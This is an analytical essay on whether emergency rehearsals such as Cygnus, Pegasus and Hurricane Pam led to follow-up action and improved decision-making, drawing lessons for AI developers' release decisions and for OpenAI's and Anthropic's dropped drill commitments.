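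By June 2020, three months into the first lockdown, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete. Officials had drafted emergency legislation and done some work on managing excess deaths, but they had not finished planning for extra capacity in hospitals and social care. Yellowhammer only partly explains the delay, since the Inquiry concluded that the board would have missed its deadline anyway. Ministers also argued that Yellowhammer had helped by giving the government about 15,000 extra staff it could redeploy during the pandemic.

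Follow-up was even worse after an earlier, smaller exercise. In February 2016, Exercise Alice rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, a deadly coronavirus that had reached South Korea the year before. It produced 12 actions, including a briefing paper on South Korea's response and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary self-isolation. The Department of Health was supposed to assign each action an owner but never did. Officials partly completed some actions, but not the briefing paper or the comparison. In September 2020, the department acknowledged that understanding the Asian response sooner might have helped it start building a testing system earlier.

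Nobody owned the lessons from Alice. Cygnus had a board, a work plan and a deadline, but most of its lessons still weren't acted on. It lacked a senior person who had to explain each missed date to people who could object. The Inquiry found the same problems recurring in exercises from 2003 to 2016. In Iran, Farahmandnia, Sartipi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 health managers for *Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises in emergencies*. One manager described good exercises that exposed weaknesses, followed a year later by the same exercise, designed without using the results.

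It is harder to say how much the missing work would have helped against Covid-19. Cygnus dealt only with flu, and its scenario began too late in the outbreak for anyone to practise stopping it. The government could have implemented all 22 lessons and still had no system for mass testing. Alice was closer to the real problem, but its scenario had only 50 confirmed cases. The Inquiry says the UK would have been "far better prepared" if it had acted on past exercises and already had the arrangements the Inquiry now recommends. That seems likely, but by combining the two, the Inquiry credits the old exercises with some of the benefits of the new arrangements.

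### Exercise Pegasus

The Inquiry recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. It also recommended that the governments publish a report within three months of every civil emergency exercise and an action plan within six months, except where national security was a reason not to. The plan would state who would take each step.

The government held the first three phases of Exercise Pegasus on 18 September, 9 October and 30 October 2025. A ministerial statement called it the largest pandemic simulation in UK history (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The design corrected several of the faults in Cygnus. The disease was an unfamiliar enterovirus from a fictional island, according to the UK Parliament record, and the three days covered emergence, containment and mitigation, so participants could practise trying to stop the outbreak. Every government department took part, as did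 the devolved governments and local emergency partnerships, only 8 of 42 of which had joined Cygnus.

Publication has been slower. In January 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that officials were still evaluating the first three phases, that a fourth phase on recovery would follow in the summer, and that the report would appear in the winter (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, published in March, also promised the full report for winter 2026, more than a year after the third phase. If the three months run from October 2025, the report was due in January 2026, and if they run from the summer phase, it was due in the autumn. An organisation that splits an exercise into stages can therefore delay its report for a long time without clearly breaking the rule. A better rule would require an interim report after each stage.

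The government used some findings before publishing them. According to the UK government's *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published* (2026), early results from Pegasus directly informed the strategy, which includes larger stockpiles of testing chemicals and equipment and a review of the data that decision-makers would need. The government acted much faster than it did after Cygnus. But the strategy also draws on the pandemic itself and on the Inquiry, so readers cannot tell which measures came from the exercise. They also cannot see which findings led to no measure, and those are the ones that need outside attention.

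### Hurricane Pam

In July 2004, about 300 federal, state and local officials met in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, to plan for an imaginary storm called Hurricane Pam. In the scenario, the storm flooded New Orleans and killed about 60,000 people. During the exercise, the participants wrote parts of a response plan, including those on search and rescue, medical care and shelter. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later. A House committee examined the exercise in *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), and a Senate committee did so in *Hurricane Katrina: A Nation Still Unprepared* (2006).

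The exercise did improve the response. Rescuers followed the approach worked out for Pam, taking people by boat and helicopter to dry ground and then on to medical staging areas. State officials also said it helped that they already knew one another. The scenario had assumed that only about a third of the population would leave before the storm, but more than a million people got out before Katrina, which is one reason the real death toll was far lower than the scenario's. Louisiana owed much of that success to Hurricane Ivan rather than to the exercise. Ivan had caused huge traffic jams in September 2004, and the state then revised its plan for sending traffic outward on both sides of the motorways.

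The weakest part was transport for people without cars. Pam's organisers concentrated on what would happen after the storm arrived and left the evacuation beforehand largely to others. They planned a follow-up workshop for unfinished subjects, but FEMA postponed it for lack of about $15,000 in travel money, according to the Senate committee, and did not hold it until the month before Katrina. In April 2005, Louisiana's transport department accepted responsibility for arranging evacuation transport under the state's emergency plan. It had made no arrangements when Katrina struck, and nobody had checked on its progress.

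### Plans that mainly reassure

The sociologist Lee Clarke has a less charitable explanation for plans that fail in this way. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), he calls some plans "fantasy documents" because they serve mainly to reassure people and would not work if anyone had to use them. His examples include oil companies' plans for cleaning up an enormous spill, a utility's plan for evacuating part of Long Island after a nuclear accident, and American civil defence plans for nuclear war. Nobody had successfully done these things on that scale, so the planners relied on experience from events that looked similar, for example by comparing a nuclear evacuation to a hurricane evacuation. The resulting plans made unfamiliar dangers look manageable and allowed the organisations to carry on. Clarke does not accuse the planners of lying, and many of them believed in their own plans.

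Cygnus is consistent with his view even though the organisers tested the official plan and wrote that it was inadequate. The reassurance then came from the follow-up instead of the plan. Hancock took comfort from a board that soon went a year without meeting, and the Inquiry concluded that exercise reports had become "an end in themselves". Some of the Iranian managers saw their exercises similarly. One told Farahmandnia and colleagues that managers attended only to get their names on the list of participants.

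Ordinary neglect still explains most of what went wrong after Cygnus. The unfinished work was largely guidance, capacity plans and an updated strategy, which officials knew how to produce but set aside for more urgent work. More staff and a firm deadline would have helped, but they would not have made a plan to evacuate cities during a nuclear war workable. Clarke's argument also only partly fits Pam. The rescue plan worked reasonably well, but the transport plan was closer to a fantasy because it depended on vehicles and drivers that nobody had organised.

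The theory is difficult to test because a fantasy document and a sincere plan with no budget look the same until somebody tries to use them. A developer's plan to withdraw a dangerous model could be either. The plan may need only practice and a person responsible for it if the model runs on the company's own servers, but it is a fantasy document if the weights are public, however carefully the staff rehearse it.

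### Publishing findings while keeping people candid

The UK government did not publish the Cygnus report until four years after the exercise. In May 2020, the *Guardian* printed a leaked version. In October, Hancock wrote to the prime minister to propose publishing it officially, citing the leak and requests from politicians, journalists and the public (*Publishing the report into Exercise Cygnus*, 2020). He released it on 20 October. Campaigners complained that it was the same document that had leaked and did not contain the full findings, according to Leigh Day's *Response to announcement of publication of Cygnus Report* (2020). The government said that it did not routinely publish exercise reports and had feared that publication would harm the pandemic response (Parallel Parliament, *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care*).

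Secrecy kept the findings from organisations that could have used them. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, learned of Exercise Alice only in 2022, through the Inquiry's work. Its chief executive told the Inquiry that knowing about issues such as quarantine would have changed local planning. The Royal College of Nursing and private care homes also had no chance to learn from Cygnus. Publication might have led some of these bodies to ask why the work had stopped, although nobody can show that ministers would have listened.

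The argument for keeping debriefs confidential is that people speak less openly when they are being judged. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli cite research on staff appraisals in which people who expected punishment became more defensive and shared less information. Lawsuits are another concern. If a company records that its executives ignored a warning in a rehearsal and a similar model later causes harm, the victims' lawyers will want that record. The company can have its own lawyers run the review in the hope of keeping it out of court, but they will probably want to limit who reads it, and may exclude the staff who have to make the changes.

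Keeping reports confidential does not guarantee frankness either. The Cygnus report was blunt while it was private, but the Inquiry found officials using jargon and euphemism to disguise unfinished work, even though the system seldom published anything. People may be hiding problems from their superiors as much as from the public.

Two rulings by the Information Commissioner, who oversees the UK's freedom of information law, suggest which documents to release and which to withhold. In *Department of Health and Social Care* (2021), issued in June, the Commissioner accepted that disclosing two reports related to Cygnus could prejudice the conduct of public affairs, but ordered the department to release them because the public interest was stronger. Leigh Day's *Information Commissioner orders DHSC to disclose pandemic surge planning documents* (2021) describes the reports as plans for allocating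 scarce care in a pandemic. A month later, in *Cabinet Office (Central Government)* (2021), the Commissioner allowed another department to withhold documents that officials had produced during the exercise. The legal grounds differed, so the rulings do not amount to a general principle, but the distinction between plans and documents produced during an exercise is useful.

After a rehearsal, a company could publish the faults it found and the changes it will make, with a deadline and the job title of the person responsible for each change. It could keep the transcript private, along with who said what and any detail that would help an attacker. Participants could then admit mistakes in the debrief without reading about themselves later, and outsiders could still ask about changes that are overdue. AI developers have published little about the results of their own drills, so even a short list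 would be an advance. The company should commit to a publication date before the exercise, when nobody knows how embarrassing the findings will be.

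## Whether rehearsal makes decision-makers readier

A company that rehearses a release decision and fixes the faults it finds will also want to know whether its executives have become better at deciding. Most of the relevant research comes from health services, which rehearse their responses to bombings, crashes and epidemics.

Researchers in this field usually sort their findings by the four levels of a model Donald Kirkpatrick published in 1959: how participants reacted to the training, what they learned, how they behaved at work afterwards, and what resulted for the organisation or the public. After a release rehearsal, executives might say the afternoon was useful (reaction) and know who can stop a launch (learning). Someone might then speak up about a late finding before a real launch (behaviour), which might prevent a harmful release (result). That result is very hard to observe because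 the release never happens.

### What the reviews counted

*What Is the Value of Health Emergency Preparedness Exercises?* (Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 86 studies of exercises for health workers, about three-quarters of them American. Participants knew more about emergency plans and felt more confident afterwards. Only a few studies looked at participants' later work or their response to a real emergency, and the reviewers could not tell whether the gains lasted.

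Two later reviews counted outcomes by level. *Educating, training, and exercising for infectious disease control* (De Rooij, Belfroid and colleagues, 2020) covered 62 evaluations of courses and exercises. *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* (Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues, 2026) covered 13 studies. The second review added a category for how well people performed during the exercise itself, because this is stronger evidence than a knowledge test but does not show what people do at work.

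| What researchers measured | De Rooij and colleagues, 62 studies | Prashanth and colleagues, 13 studies |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | 45 | 10 |
| Learning | 45 | 10 |
| Performance during the exercise | No separate count | 8 |
| Behaviour at work | 9 | 2 |
| Results for the organisation or the public | 4 | 3 |

Many studies appear in several rows. The numbers for behaviour and results are low even though de Rooij and colleagues accepted people's own assessments as well as objective measures, so a study could count under "behaviour" if participants merely reported that they had changed.

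Control groups and later follow-up are rare. Of the 13 tabletop studies, one was a randomised trial and three were quasi-experiments, which don't assign people to groups at random. Only one retested participants' knowledge later, after a week. Some participants also don't respond to follow-up. After one American course on the Zika virus, all 120 participants filled in the first questionnaire but only 59 answered the later one, and those 59 may have been the ones who got the most out of the course.

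The 2025 review by Chambers and colleagues gave useful advice on designing exercises but cannot establish whether they work. It left out studies that reported only outcomes, and it analysed only qualitative findings from the 15 it included. Ten of the 15 each described a single exercise. The review's summaries of these studies mention no control group, and only one mentions later surveys of participants, at one and six months. Readers also cannot add the findings of the different reviews together, because the reviews share some of their studies.

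Randomised trials exist on related questions, but none of the three described here compared a group that rehearsed a decision with a group that did not. The only randomised trial in the tabletop review compared virtual reality with traditional methods for teaching 83 paramedic students to sort casualties by urgency. *Effective Educational Programs for Disaster Preparedness and Management* (Delbene, Mezini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 36 studies of disaster training for nurses and rated six as high quality. One trial in that review randomly assigned 55 health workers to practise on actors alone or on a mixture of actors and computer-simulated patients, and found no significant difference. Another tested an online course on 235 nursing students and measured how prepared they felt.

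### How participants felt and what they knew

People nearly always say that an exercise has helped them. After national pandemic tabletops in the Cook Islands and Mongolia, more than 85 per cent of participants agreed that they were better prepared for a future emergency, according to *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic*. Such answers can alert organisers to a bad exercise, but they are weak evidence that an exercise participants enjoyed also made them better prepared.

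Self-ratings of readiness are more informative with a comparison group. *Using simulation-based training during hospital relocation* describes a hospital that trained staff with simulations around a move to new premises. Afterwards, 527 participants and 194 non-participants rated their readiness on a scale converted to 100 points. Participants scored 6 points higher on finding their way around their own ward, 10 points higher on handling emergencies such as a cardiac arrest, and 19 points higher on joining emergency calls elsewhere in the hospital. The last is a substantial gap of about 0.6 standard deviations, but participants still averaged only 58 on that measure. These ratings measure how ready staff felt and don't show whether they reached patients any faster.

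Following people for longer does not help much if researchers only ask for opinions. In *Development and evaluation of a leadership training program*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2008) followed 41 Chinese public health leaders for a year. The study was unusually long and its participants unusually senior, but it relied on anonymous questionnaires and interviews.

Knowledge is easier to measure, and it generally improves with rehearsal. In one study that Delbene and colleagues describe, 37 Iranian nurses heard eight hours of lectures on natural disasters, and another 37 heard the same lectures and then did a two-hour tabletop exercise about an earthquake. Both groups improved in knowledge, attitude and performance, but the tabletop group improved more and was still ahead a month later. The study was not randomised, and two more hours of any teaching might have had the same effect.

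Evidence on managers is thinner. *Multi-stakeholder disaster healthcare training as a figurine-based tabletop simulation* reports on 78 people in India, 26 of them hospital administrators, who attended lectures and then simulated disasters with miniature figures. Their questionnaire scores rose sharply, but the lectures covered the same subject as the questionnaire and would have raised most people's scores without the simulation.

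An AI company may not need a rehearsal to achieve this much. Executives who do not know that the deputy can postpone a launch but not approve one could learn this from a one-page memo. To compare the two methods fairly, the company could give one group the memo, have another group spend the same amount of time on a tabletop exercise, and question both a few months later.

### Performance in a later simulation

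A second exercise with a new scenario is a better test of whether people can use what they learned. Schumacher, Senhaji and colleagues (2022), in *Full-scale simulations to improve disaster preparedness in hospital pharmacies*, ran such exercises at four Swiss hospitals. Each pharmacy first dealt with a simulated road accident involving a bus, a lorry and leaking chemicals. Four to 14 months later, it faced a simulated terrorist attack with poison gas, shooting and a bomb. Only the chief pharmacist knew about the second exercise in advance. Four assessors checked which of the expected actions the staff carried out and scored each one from 1 to 5.

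The pharmacies completed 69 per cent of the expected actions in the first exercise and 84 per cent in the second. Every pharmacy improved, by 13 to 17 percentage points. The average time to assemble a crisis team fell from 23 minutes to five. The real improvement was larger, because the 23-minute average leaves out a pharmacy that never assembled a team.

The quality score also rose, from 3.0 to 3.6, but nearly all of the increase came from staff completing more of the actions that assessors expected. Assessors gave each missed action a score of 1, so completing more actions raises the average even if nobody does anything better. Without the missed actions, the score is roughly 3.9 for the first exercise and 4.1 for the second.

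Three of the four pharmacies had no disaster plan before the first exercise and wrote one before the second. The new plans could explain much of their progress, although the fourth pharmacy, which already had a plan and improved it, gained 14 points, about as much as the others. Without a control group, Schumacher and colleagues cannot separate the effects of practice, better plans and an easier second scenario. The study also ran until August 2020, so Covid-19 may have given some staff real practice. The assessors knew which exercise they were watching, and one of them was always the hospital's own chief pharmacist, who had reason to hope for progress.

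The result is still encouraging for a company that wants its people to follow the right steps, because the pharmacies did better months later on a disaster they had not rehearsed. If nobody tells the chair about a late finding in the first release rehearsal, the company could reasonably see a similar improvement in a second rehearsal with a different finding.

An organiser learns much less from repeating the same scenario. In an American course that Delbene and colleagues include, teams of medical students, doctors and nurses had six minutes to deal with a simulated disaster, watched a video of themselves, and tried again. At least half the teams achieved 23 of the 34 objectives on the first attempt and 31 on the second. They had clearly learned something, but they also already knew the scenario.

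Skills can fade quickly too. Another study in the same review divided 60 Iranian nursing students between a disaster game and case discussions. Students in the game group practiced frequently until they reached a set standard of fluency. Examiners tested both groups at five practical stations one week and one month after the course. The game group did better both times. The case-discussion group got significantly worse between the two tests, while the game group's decline fell just short of statistical significance. This is a concern for anyone planning a release tabletop, because a tabletop looks much more like a case discussion than like repeated practice to a standard.

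### Why consistent decisions do not prove improvement

The German surgical tabletop described earlier, in which small groups sorted the same 20 imaginary patients, is sometimes closer to decision-making than these exercises, because the groups had to ration operating theatres as well as follow a procedure. Achatz and colleagues compared decisions across six courses and found them very similar. They concluded that the course had enabled participants to make correct and consistent decisions, and that the tabletop was suitable for preparing hospital decision-makers.

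The similarity does not support this conclusion, because each course had different participants. If 18 groups of experienced surgeons make similar choices after two days of teaching, they might have made the same choices before it. Most of the doctors in the later courses were already senior physicians. The consistency could come from their medical training, the sorting rules they all used, or the cards, which may make some answers obvious.

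Achatz and colleagues could have measured improvement fairly easily. Every course contained four exercises, but they collected data only in the second. Comparing the first with the fourth, using patients of equal difficulty, would have shown whether the same participants improved.

Their data do contain one sign of learning. The course teaches surgeons to do only the minimum needed to keep as many people as possible alive, which is very different from their ordinary work. Across both versions of the exercise, the groups chose a form of treatment 185 times and never chose the full treatment that a patient would normally get. They may have learned this from the course, but 20 patients arriving after an explosion might have led any surgeon to do the same. Telling the two explanations apart would require testing a group before the course.

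The same caution applies to a company that runs one release case with several teams. To show that rehearsal has improved anyone's judgement, the company would need to compare their decisions with those they made before the rehearsal, or with those of similar people who had not rehearsed.

### The Manchester Arena bombing

On 22 May 2017, a suicide bomber attacked a crowd leaving a concert at the Manchester Arena, killing 22 people and sending another 116 to hospital. By coincidence, the region's health services had rehearsed a very similar scenario two months earlier. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) examines what that rehearsal contributed to the real response.

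Two exercises tested a new plan that set in advance how many casualties each hospital would take. At Exercise Elsa, a tabletop exercise on 22 March, 108 people, mainly commanders, discussed how to handle about 400 casualties. Exercise Socrates, on 29 March, simulated a bombing and shooting at Manchester airport. Staff worked in real time to send 187 imaginary patients to hospitals and decide on their care.

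Between August and December 2017, Skryabina and colleagues surveyed health workers who had responded to that year's attacks. They received 86 replies, 79 of them from Manchester. Thirty-six respondents had taken part in an exercise and 50 had not. The two groups differed significantly on only one of 18 measures, how well people thought their own training had prepared them. Those who had taken part in an exercise scored 3.6 and the others 3.1, a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations. With 18 comparisons, about one would look significant by chance at the usual 5 per cent level, but this gap was large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

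The two groups rated how well they had personally responded almost identically, at 4.06 and 3.94. About nine in ten people in each group said their main role had been clear. Staff who had taken part in exercises felt better trained, but did not think they had performed much better.

The study's evidence that exercises improved the response consists entirely of what people said about themselves and their organisations, so the abstract's description of it as "strong objective evidence" is wrong. No observer timed the staff or checked their decisions, and nobody compared patients' survival.

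Self-selection is another problem. One consultant recalled that some colleagues had wanted to take part in the exercises and then responded on the night. Keen people may prepare better whether or not they attend an exercise. The groups were similar in age, experience and the number of major incidents they had dealt with, but the survey did not measure keenness. Employers also passed the survey on as a link, so people with a strong story about the exercise may have been more likely to reply.

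Memory could have exaggerated the benefit as well. Staff answered roughly three to seven months after the bombing, when they knew that they had rehearsed the response and that it had generally gone well. People tend to remember events in a way that fits a satisfying story like that one. Several of the researchers also worked for Public Health England, which, according to one interviewee, had helped to test the plan in the exercises.

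Other biases could make rehearsal look less useful than it was. Nearly half of the comparison group said that they had practised their major incident plan in the previous three years. On the night, the comparison group followed the same new plan as the exercised staff and worked beside colleagues who had rehearsed it. One consultant reported being told, in effect, that others were glad somebody there knew what to do. If exercised staff helped everyone around them, a comparison between the two groups would miss much of the benefit. The survey was also small, and its result for personal performance is compatible with both no effect and an improvement of about half a standard deviation.

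The 21 interviews are more persuasive than the survey because some interviewees could name something specific they had done differently. One described keeping operating theatre space free for patients with head injuries on the night of the bombing, which they had not known to do before the exercise, and was "very clear that I behaved differently that night". Another said the exercise had exposed a problem with blood supplies, which staff fixed in the eight weeks before the bombing. A third person's account comes closest to a release decision. The casualty plan was still being developed in May, and this interviewee said leaders would not have dared to use it that night without the results of Socrates.

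These are individual recollections, but they give a believable account of how rehearsal led to action. An AI company could easily collect similar evidence. After a real release decision, someone outside the launch team could ask each participant what they had done differently because of a rehearsal, and check the answers against emails and minutes from the time.

Attendees also judged the two exercises very differently. Of the people who had attended only Socrates, 19 out of 20 said it had made a difference to their response. Of those who had attended only Elsa, two out of five said so. Five people are far too few for a firm conclusion, and Elsa was aimed at commanders, while most people who answered the survey had hands-on roles. Prashanth and colleagues treat the Manchester study as the best real-world evidence for tabletops, but Elsa was the tabletop, and respondents mostly credited Socrates,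 which Skryabina and colleagues class as an operations-based exercise.

A company does not have to stage anything lavish. Socrates used a simulation kit called the Emergo Train System, and Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues (2025) found in *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)* that such kits offer many of the learning benefits of full-scale drills at much lower cost. The kits create time pressure and coordination problems, which probably matter more than realistic scenery. This is a reason to rehearse a release as a functional exercise.

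### What resulted

Rehearsals quite often lead to new or revised written plans. Three Swiss pharmacies now have disaster plans because an exercise showed that they needed them. One of the tabletop studies in the 2026 review followed American hospitals for two years after a simulated school bus crash and measured their preparedness with a checklist. These are real results for an organisation, but the British experience with Cygnus showed that a written plan may not lead to action.

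It is much harder to show that exercises save lives or prevent harm. *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness* reports that countries in Asia, the Middle East and Africa that had exercised together said this improved their response to the 2009 flu pandemic. They were judging their own work and could not know how they would have done without the exercises. The same paper reports that participants rated the exercises lowest for identifying key gaps, yet the 2017 review found that identifying gaps in plans was the organisational benefit researchers reported most often.

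It is hard to tell whether rehearsal works because the events it prepares people for are rare. *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems’ Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* notes that there are so few large emergencies that researchers can make little use of statistics to find out what predicts a good response. It adds that the United States had spent well over $20 billion on health security since 2002 but had little systematic data for comparing programmes. Harmful AI releases are rarer still, and a company that holds back a model will usually never learn what would have happened if it had released it.

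### Stress training and medical simulation

Fields where people can practise the same task many times have better evidence. *Technology-Enhanced Simulation for Health Professions Education* (Cook and colleagues, 2011) pooled several hundred studies of medical simulation, most of them simple before-and-after comparisons. Compared with no training, simulation led to large improvements in knowledge and skills and smaller improvements in patient outcomes.

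*Mastering Sedation and Associated Respiratory Events through Simulation-Based Training* reports a small controlled trial that tested doctors in training for specialties such as radiology and family medicine on sedating a simulated patient and dealing with any breathing problems. After the first test, the researchers randomly assigned them to simulation training or a control group, and 17 in each group took a second test. Scores rose by 2.4 points in the simulation group and 0.8 in the control group. The difference is about 1.1 standard deviations, but with so few people the true effect could plausibly be from 0.4 to 1.8.

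Even here, the marking was uncertain. On the second test, the median scores the two assessors gave were 16.5 and 14, a bigger gap than training produced. This did not distort the comparison much, because the researchers averaged the two assessors' marks for every doctor. But experts will probably differ more on how well somebody handled a release decision than on how well somebody handled a breathing problem.

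The evidence is also weaker when researchers look at patients instead of trainees. *Evaluating the impact of simulation on patient outcomes*, a 2026 review of intensive care for children and newborns, included 16 studies. Some measured team performance, such as response time, and others measured patient outcomes, including deaths. The studies differed too much for the reviewers to combine them into one estimate.

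Stress exposure training prepares people to work under pressure. Trainees learn how stress affects attention and judgement, practise ways of coping, and then carry out their task under pressure that increases with each session. Saunders, Driskell and colleagues (1996) reviewed experiments on a closely related method in *The Effect of Stress Inoculation Training on Anxiety and Performance*. They found that it reduced anxiety and improved performance under stress, although it helped more with anxiety.

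One of the Manchester interviewees recalled panicking for the first couple of minutes, then finding a card that listed the actions for their role. They "just fell into training mode" and set up the control room step by step, but wondered whether this would have happened if the exercise had taken place six months earlier.

### From a practised skill to a rare choice

Practice improves judgement when people find out whether they were right. In a release rehearsal, they usually find out only what the facilitator or a panel of experts thinks. A doctor who gives too much sedative can see the patient's breathing change within minutes, instructors broadly agree on how to respond, and the doctor can try again the same afternoon. Executives deciding on a release have none of these advantages. Even if harm follows, it may be unclear whether a better decision would have prevented it.

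Much of a release decision nevertheless consists of small skills with quick feedback. Someone has to pass on a late finding with its caveat, the recipient has to repeat it back so that the sender can correct it, and someone has to find the policy clause that applies. A chair has to ask for objections before giving an opinion. People can practise each of these several times in an afternoon and see at once whether they succeeded. One rehearsal may not be enough, though. The Swiss pharmacies assembled their crisis teams much faster in the second exercise, but Schumacher and colleagues report that staff were still not repeating messages back to confirm that they had understood.

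It is much less certain that rehearsal helps people decide whether to launch a model that helped a biologist in 4 of 30 attempts. The doctor in Manchester kept theatre space free because of a single exercise, so one exercise can change a difficult choice about priorities. But the real event came within two months and closely resembled the exercise. The exercise could also teach a sound medical rule, and nobody has an equally sound rule for the biologist's email.

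Old decisions with known outcomes could provide quicker feedback. Executives could read disguised files on shuttle launches, drug approvals or past software releases, write down the probability of serious harm, and then learn what happened. Any one outcome proves little, but over 40 or 50 cases, an executive who keeps writing 2 per cent for events that happen 20 per cent of the time would notice the error. It is unclear whether people who got better at this would also judge a new AI model better.

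### Confidence that outruns skill

Rehearsal could do harm if it makes people more confident without making them more competent. An executive who has taken part in three tabletop exercises may feel entitled to dismiss a warning that would have worried a beginner.

The studies give some reason to worry that exercises raise confidence more than ability, but they do not show that this happens. Exercises reliably raise confidence. In Manchester, staff who had taken part in exercises felt better trained than other staff but rated their own performance about the same. Training may have mostly made them feel better, or they may have improved the performance of the whole hospital. In the American course that repeated a six-minute simulated disaster, by contrast, confidence rose about as much as knowledge on average. Participants' ratings of their overall knowledge rose from 49 to 79 out of 100, and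 their scores on a knowledge test rose from 51 to 77 per cent.

Participants may become overconfident in the weeks after a rehearsal, as their skills fade. The Iranian students who had discussed cases lost some of their skill within a month, and if their confidence lasted longer, they would have judged themselves less accurately at the end of the month than at the start. A simple way to measure this is to have every participant predict, before each rehearsal, whether the group will meet each objective, and have observers compare the predictions with the results. If a group's predictions become more optimistic but its results don't improve, it needs harder cases or a premortem, which at least lowers people's confidence in a plan.

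Rehearsal can also make people overconfident in the colleagues who took part. Skryabina and colleagues found that the Manchester response had relied too heavily on experienced staff who had recently taken part in exercises. In a company, everybody could defer to the one executive who attended the last rehearsal, even on questions it didn't cover.

### Habits that fit the wrong case

Rehearsal may also prepare people for a different problem from the one they face. NASA's managers had practised launch emergencies, in which the danger is obvious, and then faced one in which it was not. The UK had prepared for flu but faced a coronavirus. Interspill's *Crisis Exercises Are you wasting your time and money* blames failures in the British response partly on preparing for specific risks, and notes that the same weaknesses keep recurring despite exercises. Neither case proves that rehearsal made the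 outcome worse, because the organisations might have been just as unready without it.

Some evidence suggests that practice does not make people rigid. The Swiss pharmacies still improved when the emergency changed from a road accident to a terrorist attack, probably because both required large quantities of medicine and a clear leader. In Manchester, staff kept injured children and their parents together, which nobody had considered before the exercises. Knowing what the hospital could cope with seems to have given them the confidence to break from routine.

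In both of those examples, the new event needed roughly the same response as the old one. A harder test is an event that looks familiar but needs the opposite response. Suppose a company's executives have rehearsed three cases in which an outside expert sent a late warning about biology, and holding the launch was right each time. They may have learned to weigh evidence, or just to hold the launch whenever a biologist sends a late warning. A fourth case could show which they learned if the warning repeated something the testers had already investigated and ruled out. A fifth could contain no warning, only a test result on page 31 that does not match the summary.

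### What a company could tell its board

On this evidence, people who rehearse generally finish the day feeling readier and knowing the plan better. Though this is less certain, they will probably also carry out more of the right steps in another exercise some months later, especially if their company has fixed its procedures in the meantime.

It is plausible, but not established, that a recent rehearsal would help the company through a similar real decision. The Manchester interviews support this and suggest that the benefit depends on rehearsing in real time and on how recent the rehearsal was. An annual tabletop exercise fits these findings poorly. A shorter exercise a few weeks before each major launch would fit them better.

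The company could not honestly say that rehearsal has made its executives better at deciding when to release a dangerous model. None of these studies tested whether senior executives who had rehearsed did better than a comparison group when they later had to choose between launching and holding back. A board that hears such a claim should ask to see the decisions those executives made before they started rehearsing.

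## What AI developers have promised and what they are known to have rehearsed

OpenAI and Anthropic both promised in writing to hold exercises, but neither company's current safety policy includes the promise. OpenAI explained why it dropped the promise, while Anthropic did not list the change in its changelog. Both companies may still hold exercises, and OpenAI says it does. However, neither promise clearly covered the decision to release a model, and most of what companies have said about their exercises is about how they would respond after something had gone wrong.

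### OpenAI's safety drills

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI said that its Safety Advisory Group would call for safety drills, with a recommended minimum of one a year. The drills would build "muscle memory" for emergencies and test whether the company's planned responses could withstand pressure from its own business. The second aim is unusual for an emergency drill, and it would also suit a release rehearsal.

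OpenAI's promise to run safety drills was modest, since the yearly minimum was only a recommendation. In April 2025, OpenAI listed "Deprioritize safety drills" tenth among twelve key changes in the new version of its Preparedness Framework. It called continuous red-teaming and checks on its safeguards "a more durable approach". The new version has no other provision for drills.

The reasoning is partly sound, because a yearly drill soon goes out of date when a company releases new models every few months, whereas staff can repeat automated attacks on each one. But red-teaming does not rehearse the same framework's emergency procedure. If a risk of severe harm develops quickly, the Safety Advisory Group can process a report on a "fast track", and its chair should coordinate an immediate response with the company's leadership. OpenAI expects to need this only rarely, so without drills its staff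 will get almost no practice at it. They may also have little time to act, since OpenAI reached its August 2026 finding about Astra within days of the tests.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 describes how the company detects, investigates and reports safety incidents, but does not mention exercises. After a real incident, staff may hold a retrospective "if needed". OpenAI also reassesses the whole framework at least once a year, considering changes in the law, new model capabilities and incidents elsewhere in the industry. The company can therefore learn from past emergencies, but the published process has no step for finding faults in the plan before it is needed. A drill a month before each yearly reassessment would fill that gap with little effort.

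### Anthropic's readiness exercises

Anthropic made a more specific promise. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in May 2025, Anthropic undertook to write internal procedures for "incident scenarios" and to run exercises to make sure it was ready for them. It gave three examples:

- pausing training because a model had reached a capability threshold
- responding to a security incident involving model weights
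- responding to severe jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards) or other vulnerabilities in deployed models, including by restricting access in an emergency

Pausing training differs from the others because nobody has stolen or misused anything yet. Managers would have to stop an expensive project because of a test result, so this is the closest either company came to promising to rehearse a release decision.

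Even so, the exercise might have tested obedience more than judgement. If Anthropic had a model that required stronger security and could not provide that security immediately, version 2.2 would have required the company to pause training any model at least as capable until the security was in place. Its leaders would have needed judgement to decide whether a model had reached the threshold, but the policy specified what to do after that.

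Version 3.4, from July 2026, does not promise exercises. Its eight governance measures include protection for staff who report violations and a roughly annual outside review of whether Anthropic kept the policy's main procedural commitments. Exercises are not among those commitments, so the reviewers have no obvious reason to ask about them. The changelog calls version 3.0, from February 2026, a "comprehensive rewrite" and does not mention exercises in its entries for later versions, so Anthropic probably dropped the promise in version 3.0.

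The rewrite's main change partly explains this. Anthropic no longer commits to pausing regardless of what its competitors do, so it has no automatic pause to practise. But the change does not explain why Anthropic dropped the other two scenarios, since thieves still want model weights and users still look for jailbreaks. The change also makes rehearsing a pause more useful. Where Anthropic now promises only to "strongly consider" a pause, its leaders would have to weigh the danger against the drawbacks of pausing without a rule to decide for them, and that takes more practice than following an instruction.

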